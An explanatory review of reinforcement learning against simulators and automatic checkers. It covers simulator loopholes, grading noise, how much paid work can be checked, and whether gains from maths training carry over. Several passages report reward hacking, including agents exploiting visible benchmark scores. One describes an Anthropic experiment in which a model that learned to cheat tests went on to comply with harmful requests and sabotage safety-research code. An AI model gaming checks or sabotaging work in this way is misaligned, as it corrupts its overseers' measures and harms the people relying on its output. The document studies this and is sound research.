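Ding and Do found nine ways to score without designing anything. Training on an earlier version of the task had raised the pass rate from 18.0% to 98.7%, but they then noticed that a simple rule could pass 96.3% of the tasks by copying two limits from the prompt. The simulator was working correctly, so verifying it more thoroughly wouldn't have prevented this. They now reject any set of tasks that such rules can solve.

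They also use physics to check the physics. Ordinary neutron optics can't concentrate a beam beyond a certain density, which gives an upper limit on the intensity at a detector:

intensity ≤ source brilliance × detector area × accepted solid angle × accepted wavelength band

On tasks that reward intensity, any design more than 10% above this limit fails. This check needs no reference design and would catch many unknown bugs, though a policy could still gain reward from errors smaller than the margin. The tasks used for the training results don't apply the limit, because the model must match given values and extra intensity adds no reward. Nobody built the instruments, and the simulation leaves out gravity and background radiation.

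*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy et al., 2026) gives the model less opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors. MuJoCo simulates random arrangements of blocks and pulleys, and the model answers questions about them without controlling anything. An answer is correct if it is within 5% of the simulated value. The researchers cut simulations short when they became erratic, and discarded about 15% of questions because removing part of the arrangement or gluing parts together didn't change the answer. Scores on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad rose by 4.3 to 7.5 points. People wrote those problems, so the gain can't come from quirks of MuJoCo. But there were only 77 problems, so a gain of 5 points is about four more correct answers.

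The choice of what to reward matters as much with simulators as with compilers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026), a model writes programs that solve physics equations. With a reward only for valid output, 3% of its attempts at new kinds of equation passed. Adding a reward for accuracy raised this to 10%.

Engineers also use simulators to score a model's designs without using the scores to train it. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) does this for analog circuits and the architecture of graphics chips, and *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (2026) does it for particle detectors. In *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026), models design mechanical parts and a program calculates the stresses in them. The accepted parts tended to be close to the upper end of the allowed safety range, so the models were wasting material rather than skimping on strength.

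Comparisons with built hardware are rarer. For *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026), researchers built three flexible robots that language models had designed, and the robots moved much as they had in simulation. But the researchers chose the three from the best performers and judged the match mostly by eye. Several other designs that did well in simulation couldn't be built.

If the model also sets up the simulation, it writes part of the specification its work is checked against. Errors in the set-up can go unnoticed because the simulation still runs to the end, which *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) lists as a common failure.

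### More capable policies and longer searches

Choosing the design with the highest simulated score tends to favor designs the simulator overrates, even if the search isn't designed to exploit errors. Suppose all candidate designs are equally good, and the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top-scoring design will look about 8 points better than it is among 10 candidates, and about 19 points better among 10,000. Under these assumptions, the overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates. It can jump if the search reaches a real loophole, such as the levitating panels, which turned up by the 104th candidate.

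Some evidence suggests that stronger searches find loopholes that weaker ones miss. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to reach a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. It learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations, then wait until another monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had never discovered this, and the researchers suspected that their agent did because it explored more effectively.

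Two coding studies found very different rates of exploitation. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), 403 of 1,326 runs exploited a visible score, and more capable agents did so more often. On the engineering tasks of *OWE-Bench* (2026), only 38 of 2,912 attempts included an exploit, and none changed a model's rank. The *OWE-Bench* graders use hidden checks and their own clean copy of the code, so isolating the grader from the agent may explain much of the difference.

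More training can also hurt for reasons other than simulator exploits. In the neutron experiment, success on new tasks rose from 50.0% after 120 updates to 73.0% after 220, then fell to 56.7% after 340, while the training reward kept rising. McStas graded the new tasks too, so a physics exploit would probably have raised both the training reward and the success rate on new tasks. Overfitting to the training tasks is a more likely explanation.

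None of these studies trained policies of different strengths against the same physics engine and then measured each one on hardware. Doing so would be the most direct test of whether exploitation grows with capability. A cheaper test would replace the hardware with a second physics engine, but it would miss any errors the two engines share.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes searching for a learned simulator's errors while building it. One player looks for the policy whose simulated score differs most from its real one, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. The method needs real data, and it changes the grader as the policies improve. Brenner and colleagues did much the same by hand, patching their optics simulator after each exploit.

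## How much valuable work can be checked mechanically?

The researchers who searched for better solar panels could state their goal as a number, the energy collected in a day, but much paid work has no such measure. Two groups of researchers who built large benchmarks from real professional work both relied mainly on people to grade the results.

### What a check needs

Suppose a company wants a program to check its monthly payroll. The program needs four things:

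- **An agreed specification.** Someone has to write down the pay rules, and the people affected have to accept that version.
- **Access to the facts.** The program can confirm that 38 hours at €20 comes to €760, but not that the employee worked 38 hours.
- **An affordable check.** It has to cost less than the errors it prevents, and in training it may have to run millions of times.
- **Little noise.** The verdict should depend on the quality of the output and not on chance.

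Random grading errors weaken training even when they don't favour any particular kind of attempt. If a grader gives the wrong verdict with probability e, good attempts pass with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e. The average difference in reward between good and bad attempts is 1 − 2e, so a grader that is wrong a quarter of the time halves the signal. Errors that favour a certain style are worse, because a policy can learn that style.

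*UI-Mate* (2026) describes how to build checkable tasks for models that operate ordinary software. Writing them by hand is expensive because the instruction, the starting state and the checker all have to agree. Each checker R must at least fail the starting state and pass a known finished state:

R(start) = 0, R(finish) = 1

Both conditions are easy to meet. If the task is to delete a draft invoice, a checker that only counts invoices meets them but accepts the deletion of the wrong invoice. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage that tests whether the checker matches the instruction or merely agrees with the reference.

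### Verifier's law

Some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a law that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually do every task that is solvable and easy to verify. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, lists his five conditions for verifiability: answers are objectively right or wrong, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks real quality, and the score can rank answers rather than only pass or fail them. People can also make a task more verifiable by preparing an answer key or a set of tests.

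Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, made a similar argument in a 2025 post that MarketNews reprinted. He wrote that traditional software automates what people can specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. A model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. He thinks this explains why models improve quickly at maths and code but lag in creative and strategic work.

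The law is a useful rule of thumb, but "proportional" makes it sound more exact than it is, since verifiability has no unit. The law also assumes that the check is right. A compression test that measures only file size is easy to run, but it doesn't check whether the original data can be recovered. One objection, from an O'Reilly article, is that verification may turn out to be harder than training the models.

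Progress depends on more than verifiability. Karpathy gives the example of chess, at which GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. Chess was just as easy to check for GPT-3.5, and he attributes the improvement to what OpenAI put into the training data. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, which summarizes a later talk, he expects AI to automate everything eventually, with verifiability mainly determining the order.

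### From ciphers to legal briefs

Theorems and ciphers can be specified almost completely, and web services and chip layouts can be partly specified, but the quality of a legal brief or a research direction is mostly a matter of judgement.

| Work | What a program can check | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement is the intended one |
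| Cipher | The code computes the published function | Whether the cipher will resist future attacks |
| Web service | Responses, access rules, speed under a test load | Whether customers find it usable |
| Chip layout | Spacing rules, wiring, modelled signal timing | Whether the balance of speed, power and cost suits the product |
| Legal brief | Length, whether cited cases exist, whether quotations match | Whether the argument is persuasive |
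| Research direction | Very little, perhaps the budget | Whether the question is worth answering |

Most jobs mix work that can be checked mechanically with work that can't. A cryptographer who implements a cipher may also have to decide which cipher a product needs. An estimate of how much work is checkable therefore has to count tasks rather than occupations.

### Rating 17,951 tasks

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, had a language model rate 17,951 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The model first decided whether each task needs a physical body. About 43.9% did, and these got a score of zero. It rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features that make reinforcement learning easier, including how well someone can verify the result and how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting. The index is

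(average of the eight ratings − 1) / 9 × 100

Data entry keyers have the highest average, at 76. Computer and mathematical occupations average 56 and construction occupations 8. The index rises with pay from 34 in the lowest-paid tenth of positions to 43 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39 in the top tenth.

All eight features count equally, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that a program can check half the work. A task rated 1 for verification and 10 for everything else would score 87.5, higher than the average for any occupation. Such tasks are probably rare, because verification ratings tend to rise and fall with most of the other ratings.

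The verification ratings on their own are more informative. They average 5.2 for non-physical tasks, and at most a quarter of those tasks are rated above 7. If a rating of 8 or higher counted as mechanically checkable, at most 14% of all scored tasks would qualify. That cutoff is arbitrary, and the calculation weights a yearly task the same as an hourly one. The rubric also gives credit for checking by AI judges and for methods that might arrive within five years, which makes the figure too high for mechanical checkers. But the figure also counts no physical tasks as checkable, and a simulator could grade some of them.

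Two other models produced almost the same ranking of occupations, with correlations of about 0.97. This agreement doesn't show that the ranking is accurate, since the models may share the same misconceptions. It seems odd that mental health counsellors score slightly above the median occupation, because the rubric uses psychotherapy outcomes as its example of contested judgement. This is partly because physical work pulls the median down. The index may be useful for ranking occupations, but not for estimating the share of tasks that a program could check or the wages paid for them. A sound estimate would require trying to build the checks.

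### How people grade paid work

Benchmarks offer more direct evidence, because their creators had to find a way to grade real work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks, which professionals from 44 occupations wrote based on their own work. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts compared unlabelled work by models and people. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and experts often considered style, structure and relevance as well as correctness.

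The experts often disagreed. A verdict scores 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement between two experts is 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 71%. Two people choosing among the three verdicts at random would average 56%, so an expert's verdict is a fairly noisy reward.

Expert grading is also expensive. Grading 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, at an hour per attempt, would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. But this grader is itself a learned model, based on GPT-5, and it agreed with the experts less when it judged OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for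 experts.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, including animations, floor plans and video games. Its creators at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI tried writing a detailed rubric for each project, but some work satisfied every item and still fell short of professional standards, especially in design (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They instead asked three people to judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and took the majority verdict.

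These graders agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval, but this is weak evidence of how reliably people recognize good work. The best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects, so nearly every verdict was a rejection. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94.2% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect the agreement rate to fall as the work gets more complex.

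That 2.5% dates from October 2025 and has since been surpassed. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1% in the July 2026 update. The grading hasn't changed much, and Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* confirms that people still judge every deliverable. So models are improving at work that has no mechanical checker, though not uniformly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found on its own version of GDPval that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that Sol would win about 56% of comparisons, although Astra was ahead on a benchmark of business workflows.

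Neither benchmark is a random sample of the economy. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, team projects and search-engine optimization, whose results take time to appear. It also excludes back-end programming, which is probably easier to check than most freelance work. GDPval excludes tasks that require conversation or a lot of unwritten knowledge. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the tasks are unusually well defined and self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job. Working out what the client wants is often part of the job, and GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when the researchers gave it less context.

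Having humans grade every task by one procedure is simpler than writing 1,320 separate checkers, so programs might still have been able to check some of the tasks. But the failure of the rubrics suggests that for some projects, the hard part is writing down what a good result looks like.

### Two rejected papers

The difference between work that can and can't be checked mechanically is especially clear in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results.

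The agents completed all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People had to fix a bug in the agent software, and they extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own first approaches. They tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data, gave up quickly and wrote papers about the negative results. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no useful signal existed. A test runner wouldn't have caught this mistake, because the experiments ran correctly and the error was in the conclusion the agent drew from them.

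AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems as the human experts, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable automatic reviewer could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft and was right each time, but a program that rejects everything would have the same record, and a policy could not learn from it.

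This was a small study, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the core researchers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, a bias they disclose. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol led to similar failures, but both models now have stronger successors.

### Cheaper proofs and cheaper specifications

Even if people can specify a task, writing the specification may take too much work. In earlier verified systems, the proof took more work than the specification. The developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel reported in 2009 that the top-level specification took about four person-months. The proof took 11 person-years, and tools and libraries took another nine.

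AI has made proofs much cheaper. Philipp estimated that it cut the work on one encryption scheme from six weeks to six hours. Suppose AI made a proof like seL4's 100 times cheaper while the specification still took four months:

| | Specification | Proof | Specification's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 months | 132 months | 3% |
| After | 4 months | 1.3 months | 75% |

Making the proof cheaper still would save at most another 1.3 months. Further savings would have to come from the specification.

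Models can also write specifications quickly, but someone has to check them, and those in Qian and colleagues' experiment were often incomplete. A model's draft may therefore save typing but not much review. Tests need checking too. The engineers who repaired or retired faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro spent about 50 minutes on each, although every task already had a description and tests.

Whether a specification is worth writing also depends on how often people will reuse it. If it takes 40 hours to write and review, and saves 15 minutes of checking per output, it takes 160 outputs to recover the time. A payroll department can produce that many quickly, but a lawyer may use a specification for an unusual brief only once. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink make the same point about training environments, whose fixed cost is justified only for tasks that people do often enough. This should lead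 developers to favor standardized work, even where a one-off task is just as easy to specify.

### Carving out the checkable parts

A program can be useful even if it checks only part of a task. *Rethinking verifiability* points out that subproblems may be verifiable even if the whole is not, and that an agent can build its own checks as it works. Developers can also look for the most checkable tasks in a profession. The 122 public tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* have verifiable outcomes and cover 55 sub-industries. Checkable work therefore exists in many fields, but the benchmark can't show how common it is because its creators chose tasks that could be checked.

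Checking some parts of the work mechanically would have helped in both human-graded studies. In the original Remote Labor Index results, 17.6% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files, and one kind of failure was a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. A program could reject these before anyone looked at them. Both papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a page counter would have caught.

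The parts that can't be checked mechanically may still determine whether the work is good. Poor quality affected 45.6% of the Remote Labor Index deliverables, more than any other problem. Someone also has to choose the parts to check, decide how much each one matters and notice what is missing. A program can confirm that a case cited in a legal brief exists and is quoted exactly, but a lawyer still has to decide whether the case supports the argument and whether the argument is worth making.

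Checks save time when they only screen work for a human reviewer, but using them as the whole reward is riskier. Suppose one draft of a legal brief passes all ten checks but is poorly argued, while another is well argued but gets one citation wrong. A reward that counts passed checks scores the first draft higher, although a lawyer could fix the citation in the second in a minute.

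## Does training on checkable tasks carry over to other work?

No program can check whether a legal brief is persuasive, but a model might get better at writing briefs by training on maths and code. If skill carries over in this way, it matters less that mechanical checkers cover only part of valuable work. In experiments, training on maths often improves performance on other tasks that need step-by-step reasoning, but the gain depends heavily on the task and the base model. There is much less evidence that such training makes models more honest or careful.

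A model's skill and its honesty need separate evidence. A model that has become good at finding errors in proofs may also find the weak point in a legal brief it has written, but it could then either tell the lawyer or hide it with confident prose.

### Training only on maths

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models with strong maths results and found that most had not improved in other areas. Because those models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained a copy to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, while reinforcement learning (RL) rewarded a copy for correct final answers in its own attempts.

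*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same set of maths problems and added a second model, Gemma-3-12B-IT. Each cell below gives the percentage scores before training, after SFT and after RL.

| Benchmark | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 60.4 / 85.0 / 87.8 | 75.5 / 87.7 / 87.4 | 80.9 / 80.3 / 82.9 |
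| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 / 21.9 / 40.6 | 29.4 / 18.8 / 35.3 | 30.5 / 8.9 / 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 / 55.9 / 57.7 | 42.4 / 56.1 / 47.3 | 38.1 / 32.8 / 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 / 68.6 / 65.4 | 54.3 / 61.8 / 66.1 | 69.3 / 49.6 / 65.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 / 42.3 / 70.0 | 66.2 / 22.0 / 59.6 | 69.3 / 23.9 / 68.1 |
| HaluEval (recognizing made-up facts) | 35.7 / 2.3 / 40.7 | 35.8 / 0.0 / 29.1 | 61.2 / 0.0 / 60.2 |

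RL did much less damage than SFT in both studies. A likely reason is that RL trains the model on its own attempts instead of another model's, so it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues did find smaller changes in internal activity and choice of words in the RL model than in the SFT model.

The studies had conflicting results on whether RL on maths improves general abilities. Qwen's scores for following instructions and recognizing made-up facts rose slightly in the first study but fell by more than six points in the second. Gemma's programming score hardly changed, and its science and planning scores fell.

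The largest gain outside maths, in planning, is also the least reliable. Huan and colleagues measured a planning score of 10.7% before training, while the later study measured 54.3% for the same base model. The low score probably reflects the format of the model's answers more than its ability to plan. It also greatly raises their transfer index, which divides the average relative gain on other reasoning tasks by the average relative gain on maths. They report an index of 79.6, where 100 means equal gains. Without the planning benchmark, the scores in their table give about 15.

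Format probably also explains the zeros for HaluEval. It asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right.

### Six kinds of reasoning

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one of six domains, then tested them on all six. Fixed rules or test runs determined the reward in every domain except science, where a small model compared each answer with the reference answer.

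Scores in maths, programming and science improved after training on almost any of the six domains. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and answering questions about tables improved much only when the model had trained on that kind of task. For example, two 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained on maths scored about 1% on logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. A model built on the same base but trained on all six domains scored 39.4%.

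The researchers suggest that almost any reasoning practice can bring out a model's knowledge of maths, code and science because these subjects are common in the text used for training before RL. If so, legal writing might benefit too, since that text also includes a great deal of it. They didn't test this, and the weak transfer to puzzles suggests that developers shouldn't rely on such transfer for unfamiliar kinds of work.

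Harder training problems can also make transfer worse. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model mainly on the harder maths problems instead of the unfiltered set, it scored 5.9 points higher on a difficult maths contest but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval's short programming tasks.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested transfer between maths, code, database queries and general questions. Nine of the twelve combinations improved on the base model. Training on maths raised the score on general questions by 25.9 points, while training on database queries lowered the maths score by 4.0. *Gym-V* (2026), which trains models on visual tasks, attributes its worst drops in performance to default strategies that work in the training domain and fail elsewhere.

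### A learned grader did almost as well

None of these experiments shows that the skill carries over because the reward was sound. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this explanation by varying the prompts and the grader separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts, either maths problems or open-ended chat requests. They graded the responses with either a fixed rule that checked the final answer or a reward model trained on human preferences.

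| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, fixed rule | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test models on open-ended requests, and another language model judges the answers. Maths training scored by a fixed rule improved these answers a lot, but chat training improved them much more. Chat training also improved maths and programming about as much as maths training did, although its reward model was never given a correct answer.

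So a mechanical checker isn't necessary for this kind of gain, at least in short training runs on a small model. The runs may have been too short for the model to learn to exploit the reward model, and the verifier's soundness should matter more as training continues. Training first on maths, with the fixed rule as the checker, and then on chat gave 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard.

### New abilities or better odds?

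How far skills carry over to other work depends partly on whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Researchers often study this with pass@k, the rate at which a model solves a problem within k attempts. If RL creates new abilities, the trained model should still outperform the base model when both get hundreds of attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the opposite in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the maths benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

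This can happen if training helps with problems the model already solves fairly often and hurts on the rest. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easier and harder problems:

| | Success per attempt, easier | Success per attempt, harder | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues got similar results with all six RL algorithms they compared. A model trained on a stronger model's solutions did stay ahead of its base model at large k, presumably because those solutions contained methods the base model lacked.

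Later studies found that the result depends on the task. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reproduced the loss of coverage in maths. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found losses on some benchmarks and gains on others, with the largest gain on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model trained to write program specifications kept a clear lead over the fine-tuned model it started from.

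| Task | Attempts | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, *Beyond Correctness* | 64 | 95.2% | 92.2% |
| AIME 2024, Cheng, Huang and colleagues | 1,024 | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Cheng, Huang and colleagues | 1,024 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| BoxNet, Cheng, Huang and colleagues | 1,024 | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Program specifications, *AuXSpec* | 256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |

AIME, a maths contest, has only 30 problems a year, so each AIME difference amounts to two problems. The specification result is more convincing because the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved.

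Results from agents that take many steps are further evidence that training can add new abilities. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better with two attempts after training than its base model did with sixteen. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), on one category of tasks, the trained agent did slightly worse than its base model with one attempt but 4 points better with 64.

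Another reply is that earlier training runs were too short. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment called ProRL, in which prolonged training produced strategies that the base model didn't find even with extensive sampling, particularly in areas where the base model was weak. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result, but in their own runs, pass@256 on the training problems kept falling as training went on.

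Other studies support the more modest view. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) attributes most of the gain to models finishing their answers within the length limit and making fewer slips, and little of it to solving new problems. It didn't test prolonged training. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), RL made models much better at recalling facts, but their lead over the original models shrank as both were allowed more attempts, up to 256. This would be expected if the original models already had the facts but struggled to retrieve them.

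Lucky guesses make results at large values of k hard to interpret. GPQA-Diamond offers four answers per question, so a model that guessed at random would answer 99% of the questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On the school-level benchmark GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. A proof checker would make this test much cleaner, because it would not accept a guessed answer without a valid proof.

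The dispute matters less to the many users who can't recognize a right answer. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts is useless to them, and training that raises the rate to one in two in practice gives them a new ability.

### Choosing a strategy

Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both gains and losses. In their model, a policy first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, so its chance of success is

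P(success) = sum over strategies of P(choosing the strategy) × P(success with it)

Suppose a model uses algebra half the time and searches through cases the other half. If algebra works on all the training problems, RL might raise algebra's share to 95%. The model then does better on any new problem that algebra can solve. But on a problem that only search can solve, and where search works 40% of the time, its success rate falls from 20% to 2% because it now rarely searches, even though it still can.

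The researchers looked for such a shift in Qwen's answers to 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each question before maths training and 16 after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 attempts. Those strategies weren't necessarily new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

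*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that the ability to choose a strategy can transfer separately from the ability to carry it out. It compared two models trained in different ways on artificial tasks. One was better at long mechanical calculations and did better on MATH500, while the other, trained on a mixture of tasks, was better at keeping track of a problem's structure and did better on five harder benchmarks.

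### From Lean to anything else

Few studies test whether training against Lean improves informal maths, programming or other reasoning. Developers of Lean provers mostly evaluate them on other Lean problems, such as miniF2F and PutnamBench. Most of the evidence for transfer comes from models trained with rewards for correct final answers or for code that passes tests. These checks are much weaker than a proof kernel.

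The closest experiment is *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), which trains a model to find counterexamples and grades them with a separate symbolic checker for each theorem. On MATH-500, which asks for ordinary answers, the base model scored 13%, a model trained by imitation scored 55%, and the models trained by RL scored 65%. Most of the jump from 13% to 55% shouldn't count as transfer, because the base model failed largely by not giving its answers in the required format. The further rise from 55% to 65% is a better estimate of what RL added.

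Training with Lean could help with other work more or less than training on final answers does. Writing a formal proof forces a model to deal with every case, which might make its informal arguments more careful. But it also rewards knowledge of tactics and library names, which doesn't help a model write a legal brief. A proper test would train two copies of the same model for the same amount of computing time, one checked by Lean and one checked on final answers, then compare them on informal proofs, code and tasks outside maths. Experts would need to grade the informal proofs without knowing which copy wrote them.

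### When cheating spreads

Bad habits can carry over as well. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment with some of the coding environments it had used in training. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat the tests, then trained it with RL on tasks where those methods worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated evaluations. For example, it went along with harmful requests and sometimes sabotaged code meant for safety research.

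Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it still often misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three other measures helped more:

- preventing the cheating in the first place
- using more varied prompts in safety training
- telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting

The last of these did not stop the cheating, but the bad behaviour elsewhere largely disappeared. This suggests that the spread depends both on which outputs earn reward and on whether the model learns to treat cheating as a violation. Anthropic supplied the exploits and chose environments it knew were vulnerable, so the experiment shows that cheating can spread but not how often it does in normal training. Settling that would require replications with different models and independently designed evaluations.

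The result makes faults in test runners and proof checkers more serious, because learning to exploit them could affect the model's behaviour well beyond the task where the exploit earned reward. Sound checkers remove one source of exploits, but a model can still exploit a weak specification, for example by proving a theorem from contradictory hypotheses. Learning to do that may be less harmful than learning to tamper with a test.

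Even training that doesn't reward cheating can weaken safe behaviour. Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured how accurately models refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. RL on maths lowered Qwen's score from 74.0% to 66.3% and Gemma's from 77.1% to 75.9%. SFT on maths lowered them much further, to 24.5% and 48.9%. A reward for correct maths answers doesn't depend on whether the model refuses harmful requests, so developers have to train and test refusals separately.

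### Grading the uncheckable task

Any claim that checkable training improves uncheckable work runs into the problem that it was supposed to avoid. If no mechanical checker can grade the new task, a person or a learned model has to, and then

measured gain = real gain + change in the grader's error

Suppose a judge approves 90% of good briefs and 20% of bad ones, and half of a model's briefs are good. The judge approves 55% overall. After training, the model still writes good briefs half the time, but its bad ones are more convincing and the judge approves 40% of them. The approval rate rises to 65%, although the briefs are no better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues saw a similar effect with human graders in their experiment.

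The chat scores reported by Yin and colleagues depend heavily on the judge. The model trained on maths with a fixed rule scored 29.9% on AlpacaEval 2 with their usual judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, but only 8.9% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The chat-trained model came first with both judges, though its lead fell from 31.3 points with Qwen to 13.0 with Gemini. This agreement supports the ranking unless both judges are biased towards the same superficial features. On Arena-Hard, the chat-trained model kept its lead after an adjustment for length and formatting, which rules out the most obvious of these features as the explanation.

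*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) warns that models optimized for open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text. It proposes learning a reward that recognizes expert writing. This may well improve the text, but the reward is itself a learned grader.

Researchers can partly get around this by using tasks whose answers they know but the model doesn't. They could plant ten contradictions in a set of contracts, ask a model for a legal memo and count how many it reports. A program can do most of the counting, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the memo is. But the count covers only the planted errors, and someone still has to judge whether the memo's advice is good.
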